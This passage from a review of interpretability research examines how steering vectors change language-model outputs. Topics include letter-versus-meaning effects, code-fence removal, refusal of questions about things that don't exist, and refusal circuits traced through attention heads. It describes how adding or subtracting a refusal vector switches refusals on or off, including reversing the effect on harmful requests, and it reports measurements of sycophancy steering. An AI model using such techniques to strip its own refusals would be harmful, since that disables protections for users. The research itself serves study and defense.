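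Matching g is a broader kind of output alignment than matching the unembedding difference u_a − u_b, because g includes the response of later layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a related method to find a direction for every token in the vocabulary. The method averages the later layers' response, including the effect on later positions, over a thousand prompts, then applies the output matrix.

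Gao and colleagues instead kept several directions. They collected gradients of the logit difference for all three pairs of letters over many prompts, scaled each gradient to length 1, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that captured most of their squared length. They then chose the smallest number of directions, out of 2, 4, 8 or 16, that captured at least 90% of the squared length of gradients from other prompts. Three letters have only two independent logit differences, so two directions would suffice if the gradients were the same on every prompt. They needed 4 directions for Llama, 8 for Mistral and Gemma, and 16 for Qwen.

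These few directions form an output-sensitive subspace. On average, it contained 15.4% of the steering vector's squared length, compared with less than 0.5% for a random direction. Gao and colleagues then steered separately with the component inside the subspace and with the remainder, adapting a method from *DecodeShare* (2026), which removes a subspace from the hidden state and measures what changes. The component kept 96.3% of the full vector's index effect. The remainder kept 1.0%, despite having 84.6% of the squared length. Rescaling the remainder to the full vector's length did not help, whereas rescaling the component raised its index effect from 20.7 to 39.0 points.

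With the letter component removed, the remainder of the vector moved the target label by only 0.6 points, so it did not promote the intended meaning either.

Part of this result follows from the choice of subspace. A small steering vector can change which letter the model chooses only through the gradients of the letters' logits, and the subspace contains most of those gradients. A vector that changed the model's judgment would also have to change the letter, so it would probably act mostly through the same subspace. The removal test therefore shows that a small part of the vector carries the effect. Reassigning the letters provides the evidence that this part follows the letter instead of the meaning.

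The first-order predictions matched the measured logit changes well. At a quarter of the usual strength, the correlation was 0.96, and the predictions explained 91% of the variance. At full strength, the correlation was 0.83, and they explained 68%. The predicted changes were still about the right size on average, but the measured changes for individual prompts deviated more from them.

Gao and colleagues also steered with simpler directions, rescaled to the original vector's length. The difference between the two letters' unembedding vectors had 71% of the original vector's index effect, while the average gradient had 194%. Unembedding vectors alone can therefore steer the same way at this depth, but the gradient, which takes later layers into account, has a much stronger effect. Directions built from unembedding vectors also worked best near the output in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable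 and Steerable in Language Models*.

Output alignment is therefore part of the mechanism here, and it causes the change in answers. But it is also a sign that the vector controls the answer's letter instead of its meaning. A close match with "C" is desirable only if the goal is to make the model answer "C" regardless of what that option says.

### A false repair

A similar problem appears when researchers steer a model to correct its mistakes. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had to say whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model always answered "entailment". A vector added at layer 13 of 16 made it answer every contradiction correctly. The same vector cut its accuracy on entailment questions from 99.6% to 40.4%, and it answered "contradiction"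 on 298 of 500. The correct answers on contradictions therefore don't show that the vector repaired the model's reasoning.

On three other benchmarks, adding a constant to the label's logit gave the same accuracy as adding the vector. The vector also had its full effect when added only at the final label, and no effect when added only during the preceding reasoning. These results all suggest that the vector directly promotes the label, but the paper is inconsistent about steering strength. According to the text, no strength corrects the contradictions without damaging the entailments, yet the table lists perfect accuracy on the whole benchmark at three lower strengths. The 40.4% may therefore result from steering too strongly rather than from a flaw present at every strength.

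### Where the meaning has more influence

The NormBank result does not hold for every task and model. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, the average over models again favored the original letters under all five reassignments, but Qwen favored the meaning under all five. Qwen was also the most accurate model without steering. Accuracy alone does not explain the difference, though, because Gemma was well above chance and favored the original letters most strongly.

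On Social Chemistry 101, where models judge actions as bad, ok or good, the average result favored the meaning over the letter under every reassignment of the letters. The task may explain this, but Gao and colleagues also steered three of the four models nearer the middle of the network than they did on NormBank. Steering at that depth also favored meaning on NormBank, so depth could account for much of the difference between the two datasets. They also used a different steering strength and paired the examples differently.

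Even on NormBank, the vectors carried some information about meaning. When the models answered with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", the original vectors still promoted the target word over the source word. Gao and colleagues strengthened this effect by building a vector under each of the six letter assignments and averaging them. The balanced vector favored meaning in three of the four models, and in Mistral it nearly eliminated the preference for the original letters. Balancing reduced Mistral's gain with the original letters from 4.62 to 1.26 but raised its gain on the label words from 2.85 to 3.91. The balanced vector would therefore have scored much worse than the original on a test that used only the original letters.

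A vector can follow the meaning of the answers in one set of questions without controlling it in general. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a vector to favor correct answers and averaged their measurements over different option labels. In Gemma 3 4B, the vector promoted the correct answer when the model already preferred it, but promoted the wrong answer when the model preferred that one. The vector seems to have strengthened the model's existing preferences, and reassigning the letters would not reveal this.

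Free-form answers can also disagree with multiple-choice answers. Gao and colleagues tested the hallucination, refusal and sycophancy vectors of Panickssery and colleagues on two Llama 2 models. Three language models graded the free-form answers from 0 to 10, and their grades agreed closely with human grades on a sample.

| Behavior | Multiple choice, change in log-probability gap | Free-form answers, change in grade |
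|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| Hallucination, 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 |
| Refusal, 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 |
| Refusal, 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 |
| Sycophancy, 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 |
| Sycophancy, 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 |

The refusal vector strongly promoted the refusing option but did not make either model refuse more in open-ended answers. At least in the smaller model, the sycophancy vector made open-ended answers more sycophantic but did not strongly promote the sycophantic option. Swapping A and B left the refusal vector's multiple-choice effect almost unchanged, so the effect followed the meaning of the options rather than their letters.

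## Steering with directions built from unembedding vectors

A direction built from the unembedding vectors of chosen tokens aligns with those tokens by construction. Steering with it tests whether a direct push toward them is enough to change a model's behavior. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. Steering worked completely for one behavior and partly for another.

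### Removing a code fence

When asked for JSON, a common data format, Gemma wraps its answer in a code fence, the row of three backticks that marks a block of code. Plain JSON starts with an opening brace, so whether a fence appears depends on the first token. Galeone and colleagues took the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors and scaled it to length 1:

d = (u_brace − u_fence) / |u_brace − u_fence|

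They added 3.5d at each of layers 20 to 25, the last six in the model. The unsteered model used a fence on all of their simple arithmetic questions. Steering eliminated the fences, and every steered answer was correct and valid JSON. At strengths below 2.5, the vector changed nothing. This sudden switch is consistent with a steady rise in the brace's logit, because the output stays the same until that logit exceeds the fence's.

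None of 100 random vectors of the same length removed the fence, and neither did any of 10 vectors made from irrelevant token pairs. The token pairs are the better control because they show that the vector has to favor the right tokens. Each of the six additions may be a larger change than the paper suggests, though. The reported size is 0.6% of the hidden state's length, but that length is about 70 in the last layers according to the appendix, which would make each addition about 5%.

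Galeone and colleagues also computed a difference of means between runs with and without a fence, and found it nearly orthogonal to d. It must have some component along d, because the states' components along d also separate the two kinds of run. But the prompts for the runs without a fence included an extra instruction, so most of the difference probably reflects that instruction and its other effects. Someone who compared only this vector with the unembedding vectors would have found almost no alignment, and might have wrongly concluded that a direct push couldn't control the behavior.

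### Sufficient near the output

The fence result is good evidence, though not quite proof, that the direct route is sufficient for this behavior at late layers. Five of the six additions came before the last layer, so later layers could still respond to them. Adding d only after layer 25 would show whether the direct route is sufficient. Galeone and colleagues also copied the hidden states at layers 20 to 25 from a run without a fence into a run with one, which removed the fence in all 10 trials. This is weak evidence about the route, because the state after layer 25 already determines the next token.

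The effect of these directions depends heavily on the layer. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* tests vectors made only from the unembedding vectors of tool names. When every name began with a different token, these vectors switched the model's choice of tool for all 210 tested pairs at the last layer of three models, but for at most 9 pairs about halfway through the layers.

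Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, tried something similar at layer 11 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", for example, they added the difference between the two words' embeddings. On a scale from 0 to 2, a language model scored the steered text 0.43 on average, compared with 1.28 for text steered with a difference-of-means vector of the same length. The embedding vector also made the text much less fluent. Given the start of a sentence about the government moving public reserves, the model wrote about the bank of a river when steered with the embedding vector, and about a bank for safekeeping when steered with the difference of means.

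The vector in that example came from Llama's input embeddings, so it doesn't necessarily promote "bank" in the output, even though the example looks like a push toward a word without its intended meaning. The comparison mainly shows that a word's input embedding is a poor substitute for a direction taken from the middle of the network.

Even when directly promoting a token is enough to produce a behavior, other steering vectors for the same behavior may work differently. Promoting a brace removes the code fence, but a difference-of-means vector built from an instruction not to use a fence could also change how later layers process the request.

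### Detecting and controlling

A vector d can also serve as a detector. We compute d · h, instead of adding d to the hidden state h, and use the result to predict whether a behavior is present. The fence direction both steers and detects well. We have no general reason to expect one vector to do both, because detection requires separating two groups of states, while steering requires changing something that affects the output.

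Suppose that two groups of hidden states differ on average by a vector m, and that the matrix S describes how states vary within each group. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same S, the best linear detector is

w = S⁻¹ m

This gives more weight to directions where the states vary little within a group. For example, if the group means differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, and the within-group variance is 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second, then w = (1, 100), which points almost entirely along the second coordinate. This w detects the group better than the difference of means does, but it steers much worse if later layers use only the first coordinate. A step of length 1 moves that coordinate by just 0.01 along w, compared with 0.71 along the difference of means.

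Sadeghi and Becker found a milder version of this in real models. Their best detectors scored a random example with the concept higher than a random one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, the best detector had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well in the main experiments.

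Directions that detect which values a text emphasizes can be almost unrelated to contrast vectors for the same values. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B and reported an average absolute cosine between 0.025 and 0.037 from layer 8 to layer 28.

### Questions about things that don't exist

Gemma's second behavior was to invent answers to questions about things that don't exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" It did this for about 70% of them. From layer 5 onward, a linear classifier could perfectly separate these questions from questions about real things, and so could the difference of means between the two groups. But adding the difference of means made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

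Galeone and colleagues then built two directions from the unembedding vectors of words that often begin each kind of answer. They call the first the detection direction, because it also separates invented things from real ones, and the second the intervention direction. "Caution" and "refusal" are more descriptive names, since both directions are built from the vectors of output words.

| Direction | Average of these tokens | Minus the average of these |
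|---|---|---|
| Caution | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The caution direction pushes the model toward words such as "Unfortunately". Adding it at layers 20 to 25 reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40% on 100 questions, and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real things.

The paper mainly measures the gap between detecting and controlling by the cosine with the refusal direction, which is 0.12 for the caution direction and −0.06 for the difference of means. The second value is small, but its negative sign is consistent with the vector's effect, since adding the vector made refusals rarer.

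The first value may come mostly from the word lists. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" is added in one and subtracted in the other. Suppose that the tokens' unembedding vectors, apart from any part they all have in common, are equally long and at right angles. The cosine is then

(1/5)(1/4)(1 + 1 − 1) / (√(10/25) · √(8/16)) ≈ 0.11

Galeone and colleagues found cosines of 0.12 to 0.20 in four models, with nearly identical values in Gemma before and after instruction tuning. They used the same word lists in every model, and the overlap between the lists would produce a similar cosine in each. They instead interpret the consistency as a general feature of how language models relate their internal knowledge to their output.

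### The 15-degree rotation

To bridge the gap, Galeone and colleagues rotated the caution direction toward the refusal direction:

d_θ = cos θ · d_caution + sin θ · d_perp

Here d_perp is the part of the refusal direction orthogonal to the caution direction, scaled to length 1. They tried several rotation angles on 20 questions about invented things. The unsteered model refused 60% of the questions. The caution direction alone raised this to 85%, a rotation of 15 degrees gave 90%, and d_perp alone gave 80%. Each question is worth 5 percentage points, so these differences are too small to show which angle is best. They also aren't evidence that the refusal direction controls refusals better than the caution direction does.

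The researchers then tested the 15-degree direction on new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% on 30 questions with obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% on 30 with subtler ones, such as a question about who signed the Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly refused only 1 of 55 questions about real things. At a lower strength it wrongly refused none, but refusals on the two sets of invented names reached only 57% and 33%.

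These are useful gains, but the test compared the rotated direction only with no steering. At 15 degrees, the caution direction still makes up 93% of the rotated direction's squared length, so it might have done as well without the rotation. The experiment shows that a direction built from output words can produce many more refusals on new questions, but not that combining detection with control was the reason.

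The outputs under excessive steering also suggest that the direction promotes tokens directly. Llama 3.2 1B normally refuses questions about invented things, but it answered them when Galeone and colleagues subtracted the caution direction. When the steering was too strong, Llama wrote "TokTokTok..." and Gemma repeated "Paris". The caution direction subtracts a list of words that includes "Paris" and "Tokyo", and "Tok" is the first piece of "Tokyo" in Llama's vocabulary, so subtracting the direction promotes both tokens directly. Galeone and colleagues instead attribute the Llama result to a mechanism that copies names.

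The researchers conclude that the cosine between a difference of means and the token-built steering direction doesn't predict whether a behavior can be steered. This cosine was near chance for both code fences and invented answers, even though steering removed every fence. Two good detectors for invented things also had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so there is no single detection direction to compare with the steering direction. The researchers suggest checking instead whether the steering direction also works as a detector. The fence direction detected its behavior almost perfectly, while the refusal direction ranked only about 70% of pairs of invented and real questions correctly. Because this comparison covers only two behaviors, the link between detection and steering is still a hypothesis.

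A difference of means *can* make a model answer "I don't know" more often if it contrasts the right states. Sadeghi and Becker took a model's average state on trivia questions it got wrong in all six attempts and subtracted its average state on questions it got right at least once. Steering three models with this vector raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points on questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. Random directions with the same side effects raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. On questions where the models confidently repeated a wrong answer, the vector raised it by only 2 to 5 points.

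The two studies' results probably differ because their vectors are built from different contrasts. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the models declined to answer 68% to 92% of the questions that had no correct attempt, so their vector mostly separates declining from answering correctly. Galeone and colleagues' difference of means separates invented things from real ones, and Gemma answered most questions about invented things as if they were real.

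### Keeping only the part that favors certain words

The fence and caution directions came directly from the output matrix. In *Locus*, Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) started with ordinary differences of means and restricted them to the unembedding vectors of relevant words. Their tasks were making models less toxic, turning positive film reviews negative and reducing sycophancy. For each task, they picked about 140 words that were unusually common in one of the two contrasting sets of texts.

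The version most relevant to output alignment works on the whole residual stream. At each layer, the method selects 10 of these words and approximates the hidden states as weighted sums of their unembedding vectors. The steering vector is the difference of means between the approximations, so it lies entirely in the span of the chosen unembedding vectors.

A second version keeps the ordinary difference of means but applies it only to the 32 to 49 attention heads, out of roughly 1,000, whose outputs these words approximate unusually well. The full method, LocUS, restricts the vectors within those selected heads. The table gives the percentage of toxic answers, the percentage of positive reviews and a sycophancy score from 0 to 100, and lower is better for all three.

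| Task and model | No steering | Difference of means | Restricted to words | Selected heads | LocUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Mistral 7B | 23.7 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Toxicity, DeepSeek 7B | 24.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Positive reviews, Mistral 7B | 63.0 | 25.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Positive reviews, DeepSeek 7B | 65.8 | 36.5 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
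| Positive reviews, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 31.8 | 26.4 | 7.0 | 11.9 |
| Sycophancy, Mistral 7B | 66.5 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 59.3 | 52.0 |
| Sycophancy, DeepSeek 7B | 57.0 | 41.5 | 55.9 | 31.5 | 14.9 |
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 82.2 | 83.8 |

Restricting the vector to words improved on the ordinary difference of means in all six tests of toxicity and sentiment. The paper's claim that this version steers too weakly is true only of sycophancy. The part of a steering vector that favors particular words can evidently be enough to steer properties that show up in those words.

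These results don't show that the vectors act directly, because the researchers added them at every layer and later layers could respond. They also chose a separate strength for each method, letting perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it) rise to up to double its original value. The restricted vectors raised perplexity more than the ordinary ones in all six of those tests, so some of their advantage may come from stronger steering.

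Head selection explains more of LocUS's success than the restriction to words. Selecting heads beat the ordinary difference of means in all nine tests. Adding the restriction improved five results and worsened four, including all three for Llama, although the paper mentions only one case where it did worse. The largest improvement, for sycophancy in DeepSeek, came with a perplexity of 20.4, compared with 10.7 for the unsteered model. Tallini and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only properties that differ in vocabulary, and that it tends to make text less fluent.

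When Todd and colleagues rebuilt an antonym function vector from the words it promotes most, the new vector had almost none of the original's effect. The right antonym depends on the prompt, unlike an insult, which is toxic in reply to almost any question.

### Good detectors that push the wrong way

Tallini and colleagues also compared LocUS with Inference-Time Intervention, an earlier method that steers the heads where a classifier best detects the property. LocUS did better in eight of nine tests, and Inference-Time Intervention even increased toxicity in DeepSeek, from 24.1% to 33.2%. Tallini and colleagues point out that many heads contain enough information to detect a property, but few write it strongly into the residual stream. *COMPASS* (2026) similarly notes that one can compute a difference of means for every head, whether or not the head affects the model's output.

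Steering with the vectors from some attention heads suppresses the concept they would be expected to promote. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed difference-of-means vectors from the outputs of individual heads in three models, for five concepts including truthfulness and wealth-seeking. They kept the vectors that detected their concept well, steered with each at more than 40 strengths, and measured the effect on multiple-choice answers. For each of the 15 model-concept pairs, they picked the three vectors that most strongly promoted the concept and the three that most strongly suppressed it, then tested all 90 on new questions.

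Many of the inverted vectors kept their reversed effect. One vector in Qwen 2.5 14B ranked wealth-seeking examples above others 97% of the time, but adding more of it made wealth-seeking answers steadily less likely. The researchers found inverted vectors in every combination they tested, but because they searched for the strongest cases, their results don't show how common these vectors are.

To predict a vector's sign without generating text, Torop and colleagues steered one head and looked at later heads that also detect the concept. The vector's score was positive if the later heads' outputs moved as they do when the concept is present, and negative if they moved the other way. This score ranked a regular vector above an inverted one 91% of the time, and its sign alone was right for 81% of the vectors.

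They then used the score to correct Inference-Time Intervention, reversing the vector at any head with a negative score. This improved results in 27 of 30 experiments on open-ended text, so the problem isn't limited to choosing letters in multiple-choice questions. In Gemma 3 12B, the average truthfulness score was 0.71 without steering. With the original method, the score stayed at 0.71 when the vectors were meant to promote truthfulness and rose to 0.75 when they were meant to suppress it. With the corrected signs, promotion gave 0.82 and suppression gave 0.65.

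Some vectors may be inverted because these heads counteract the concept, though Torop and colleagues don't claim to explain the inversion. If a head responds to wealth-seeking by writing something that opposes it, the head would be active when wealth-seeking is present, so its output would be a good detector. Adding more of that output would suppress the concept. Such behavior would not be unusual, since Janiak and colleagues found heads that cancel an earlier head's output, and most of the later directions that Ahmad and colleagues measured opposed the main signal.

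These vectors came from head outputs rather than unembedding vectors, so they don't show that output alignment can also have the wrong sign. A next step would be to map each vector into the residual stream and compute its dot product with the unembedding vectors of the words it should promote. If the inverted vectors had negative dot products, output alignment could be used to identify reversals that detection accuracy misses. If the dot products were positive, later layers would have to be reversing the vectors' direct effect on those words' logits.

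## Refusal: alignment that appears only after attention heads act

Refusals mostly open with a few stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". A steering vector could plausibly cause refusals by promoting those words, and Galeone and colleagues got more refusals with directions built from such tokens. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Stephen Cheng, Sarah Wiegreffe and Dinesh Manocha traced how refusal vectors made in other ways affect later parts of a model. Some of these vectors promote no sensible words when compared directly with the unembedding vectors, but attention heads turn them into vectors that promote words like "forbidden".

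The researchers studied instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, their main vector was the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones. They added it at one layer, at every position of the prompt and the answer. The steered models refused 97% to 100% of 100 harmless requests, compared with 1% or less without steering. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase, so this measure alone can't show whether steering made the model classify requests as harmful or only made it more likely to write "I cannot".

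### Where a head looks and what it writes

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) divides an attention head into two circuits with separate matrices. Queries and keys determine where the head looks, while values and outputs determine what it copies and writes. At position i, the head writes

Σ_j a_ij W x_j

Here x_j is the normalized state at position j, and W combines the head's value and output matrices. The attention weights a_ij come from the queries and keys, are never negative and add up to 1.

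Attention weights are easy to inspect, because we can plot them and see which positions a head attends to. The information the head moves from those positions is harder to interpret. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes it as a dense vector whose coordinates need not correspond to anything a person could name. A steering vector changes every x_j, so it could change which positions the head attends to or what information it moves from the same positions.

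### Tracing steering through a whole answer

Activation patching usually compares two prompts and one predicted token. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha compared the same text with and without steering, and extended the method to whole answers. They treated the model as a network of connections, each from one component's output to a later component's input. For each connection, they asked how far the unsteered model would move toward the steered model's next token if only that connection carried the steered signal. They measured this using the logit of the steered model's next token minus the logit of the unsteered model's next token.

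They repeated this at each position of an answer, giving both runs the same answer up to that point. They skipped positions where both runs chose the same token and averaged the results over the rest. Llama has more than 124,000 connections after the steered layer, too many to patch one by one, so they estimated each connection's effect from gradients at ten steering strengths.

A circuit here is a set of connections that carries most of the effect. The researchers let only the highest-scoring connections respond to steering and reset the others to their unsteered values. About 10% of the connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen were enough to recover 85% of the change in the logit difference. The remaining connections recovered almost none of it.

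### Three vectors, one circuit

For Gemma and Llama, the researchers also trained two vectors at the same layer as the difference of means, one to make example answers more likely and the other to favor the desired answer in a pair over the undesired one. The cosines between the three vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but each pair of circuits shared about 90% or more of the smaller circuit's connections. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large carried less than 10%.

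The raw vectors also favored different words. In Llama, the vector trained on pairs favored "cannot", while the difference of means favored no recognizable words. Both used much the same circuit, so comparing their favored words could wrongly suggest that only the first worked through words.

The three methods were not fully independent, because the learned vectors were trained partly on answers the model gave while steered with the difference of means. Random circuits are also a weak baseline. Any change that makes a model refuse may have to pass through many of the same late connections. Comparing against the circuit for a vector that steers a different behavior would show how much of the circuit is specific to refusal.

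### Freezing where the heads look

Few of the most important connections led into queries or keys. In Gemma, none of the top 100 did, while 16 led into values, 50 into feed-forward networks and 34 into the output matrix. Queries and keys received about 44% of the connections in the full Llama and Qwen circuits, but these were mostly the weaker ones.

To test this directly, the researchers ran the model twice for each new token. They first ran it without steering and recorded every attention weight, then ran it with steering but made it use the recorded weights. Other versions of the test removed other effects of steering. The table shows how many harmless requests the steered models still refused. The last column also includes the reverse test, in which the researchers gave the model harmful requests and subtracted the vector.

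| Effect removed | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Average loss, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 98% | |
| Changes in attention weights | 97% | 86% | 93% | 8.8 points |
| All changes in values | 43% | 1% | 51% | 64.0 points |
| The vector's own contribution to values | 65% | 11% | 81% | 47.0 points |
| The vector's own contribution to feed-forward inputs | 71% | 47% | 38% | 45.2 points |

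The paper reports an 8.83% loss from freezing attention, but this figure is an average of percentage-point drops. The loss is about 10% of the effect steering had relative to the unsteered models. By either measure, most of the steering effect doesn't require the heads to change which tokens they attend to.

Freezing attention removes the vector's immediate effect on the attention weights, but the vector can still affect them through the words already generated. The frozen weights are recorded from an unsteered run on the answer the steered model has written so far, so once that answer begins "I cannot", they already reflect a refusal.

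The test with frozen values is more informative about output alignment, because the steering vector still reaches the output matrix through the residual stream and the feed-forward networks can still respond to it. In Llama, refusals still fell from 97% to 1%, so the raw vector's direct effect on the output is not enough to produce refusal there. In Gemma and Qwen, about half of the refusals remained, so other routes could contribute more in those models. The losses can't be added up to find each route's share, because the routes depend on one another.

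### The steering value vector

We can calculate part of what a head writes in response to steering without running the model. Before the head reads position j, the model normalizes the steered state, which has root-mean-square size r_j, using this layer's weights g:

x_j = g ⊙ (h_j + αv) / r_j

Substituting this into the head's output gives two terms:

Σ_j a_ij W(g ⊙ h_j) / r_j + α c_i W(g ⊙ v), where c_i = Σ_j a_ij / r_j

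The first term is what the head copies from the ordinary states. The second comes from the steering vector, and Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha call its fixed part the steering value vector:

s = W(g ⊙ v)

The calculation for the reasoning vectors of Sinii and colleagues gave the same extra term but ignored normalization. Including it adds the scale c_i, which depends on the prompt. The head's extra push on token t, up to the final normalization, is

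u_t · (α c_i s) = α c_i (u_t · s)

The attention weights can't be negative and the sizes r_j are positive, so c_i is positive, and multiplying every token's score by it doesn't change their order. The final normalization only multiplies by another positive factor and by fixed weights, which we can include in u_t. The prompt therefore changes how strongly this term affects the scores, but not which tokens it promotes most.

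For example, suppose a head reads two positions with sizes 50 and 100, and s scores 100 for "forbidden" and 80 for "cannot". With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, c_i is 0.019, so at α = 1 the pushes are 1.9 and 1.52. Reversing the weights lowers c_i to 0.011 and the pushes to 1.1 and 0.88, but "forbidden" still gets the larger push.

If the two positions had equal sizes, reversing the weights would change nothing. This helps explain why freezing attention had so little effect when the vector was present at every position. If we steered only some positions, c_i would include only those, and the head's attention weights would matter more.

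The same algebra shows how alignment can appear after a head. The score of token t can also be written as

u_t · W(g ⊙ v) = (Wᵀ u_t) · (g ⊙ v)

The head promotes "forbidden" if the weighted steering vector points along Wᵀ u_t, which may be nearly perpendicular to u_t. This is one part of the indirect effect.

### Steering that does change where a model looks

Other kinds of steering depend heavily on attention weights. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) studies vectors added to a head's queries instead of to the residual stream. A head uses its queries only to compute attention weights, so such a vector can affect the steered head's output only by changing those weights.

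*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) gives a counterexample in which steering changes the hidden state itself. It studies looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, on graph tasks. In one model, copying only the attention patterns from a steered run into an unsteered one raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%. Copying unsteered patterns into the steered run lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 68.1%. In another model, Ouro, the steered patterns alone produced 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 under full steering and none without steering.

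This steering used a fitted map of the state, so it differs from adding a refusal vector. The difference in tasks probably matters too, because a model has to find the right place in the prompt to follow a link in a graph, whereas a refusal vector can supply much the same signal at every position.

### Which heads are readable

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha applied the logit lens to the steering value vectors of heads with high patching scores. The table shows the first five tokens from some of the resulting unfiltered lists, with Chinese tokens translated. Layers and heads are numbered from 0.

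| Vector | Where it is read | Highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trained on example answers | Raw vector | disambiguazione, httphttps, Lähteet, bpy, StoryboardSegue |
| | Layer 16, head 1 | prohibition, ########., DockStyle, forbidding, prohibiting |
| | Layer 17, head 7 | ciudad, dis, ÔNG, never, riffe |
| Llama, difference of means | Raw vector | istan, nowhere, sympath, Raymond, slang |
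| | Layer 15, head 15 | forbidden, prohibited, neither, forbid, Neither |
| | Layer 14, head 19 | Rif, forfeiture, Pent, youth, legalization |
| Qwen, difference of means | Raw vector | illegal, lawful, unlawful, unethical, illegally |
| | Layer 22, head 4 | strictly forbidden, forbid, forbidden, prohibited, illegal |
| | Layer 35, head 2 | but this, this is also, another kind, This, this is not |

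The contrast is clearest in Llama, where the raw vector gives a list of tokens that looks like noise, while passing it through head 15 of layer 15 gives a list about prohibition. In Qwen, the theme was already readable from the raw vector. The last Qwen head in the table also gives a coherent list, but of ways to begin or qualify a sentence rather than words for refusal.

Head 1 of layer 16 in Gemma favored words for "forbidden" with all three kinds of vector. Head 6 of layer 25 favored words related to harm with the difference of means and the vector trained on pairs, but none of those words reached the top 100 with the vector trained on example answers.

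Another Gemma head, number 6 in layer 17, had an incoherent list until the researchers reversed the sign of its steering value vector. The list then showed words related to harm, which means that steering makes this head suppress those words. This agrees with the head's strongly negative patching score, which means that its response moved the model away from the steered answer. The researchers suggest that writing a concept through some heads may force others to write its opposite, perhaps because the model packs many concepts into the same dimensions.

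Heads in the same layer can oppose each other. Qwen's head 6 in layer 22 has almost the same list as head 4 in the table once its sign is reversed, so one head promotes "forbidden" and "prohibited" while the other suppresses them. The lists don't show how far the two cancel, since that depends on how strongly each head writes.

### From readable tokens to a mechanism

A steering vector may promote words even if the raw vector doesn't align with their unembedding vectors. For example, the raw backtracking vector of Ward and colleagues scored low for "wait" and "but". Calculating its steering value vectors could show whether later attention heads turn it into output that aligns with those words. Even if they don't, feed-forward networks might, because they also respond to steering. These networks are nonlinear, so no single matrix gives their response on every prompt.

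Readable heads need just as much caution, because the paper's figures show only selected tokens from each top 20, which makes the themes look cleaner than they are. For head 7 of layer 17 in Gemma, the figure shows "never", "ephemeral" and "malignant", but the full list also includes "ciudad", "jButton" and "Allgemeinen". Summing the steering value vectors of all heads for the same steering vector gives "#" and "FormTagHelper" as the top two tokens, although "sickening" comes third.

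A head can also promote words on one theme whatever its input. In Gemma 2 2B, each head can write to only a 256-dimensional subspace of the 2,304-dimensional residual stream. If many directions in that subspace promote words for prohibition, unrelated vectors may produce such words too. Running random vectors and steering vectors for other concepts through the same head would test this. The agreement between the three refusal vectors doesn't test it, because they might share a component that the head reads, or the head might produce prohibition words for almost any input.

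Unlike the token lists alone, patching provides evidence that the selected heads matter. But a head's patching score reflects every change steering makes to its output, including changes passed on from earlier layers. The removal test isolates the steering value vectors but removes them from all heads at once. Neither result shows that head 1 of layer 16 causes refusals *by promoting* "forbidding".

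That explanation would be incomplete anyway, because refusals usually begin with "I", not "forbidding". The head's output may represent that something is prohibited, and later feed-forward networks may promote "I cannot" in response. One could test this by removing the steering value vector from this head alone, then separately removing only the vector's component along the unembedding vectors of the prohibition words. If removing the whole vector reduced refusals but removing that component did not, the vector's alignment with those words would be a by-product of what the head contributes.
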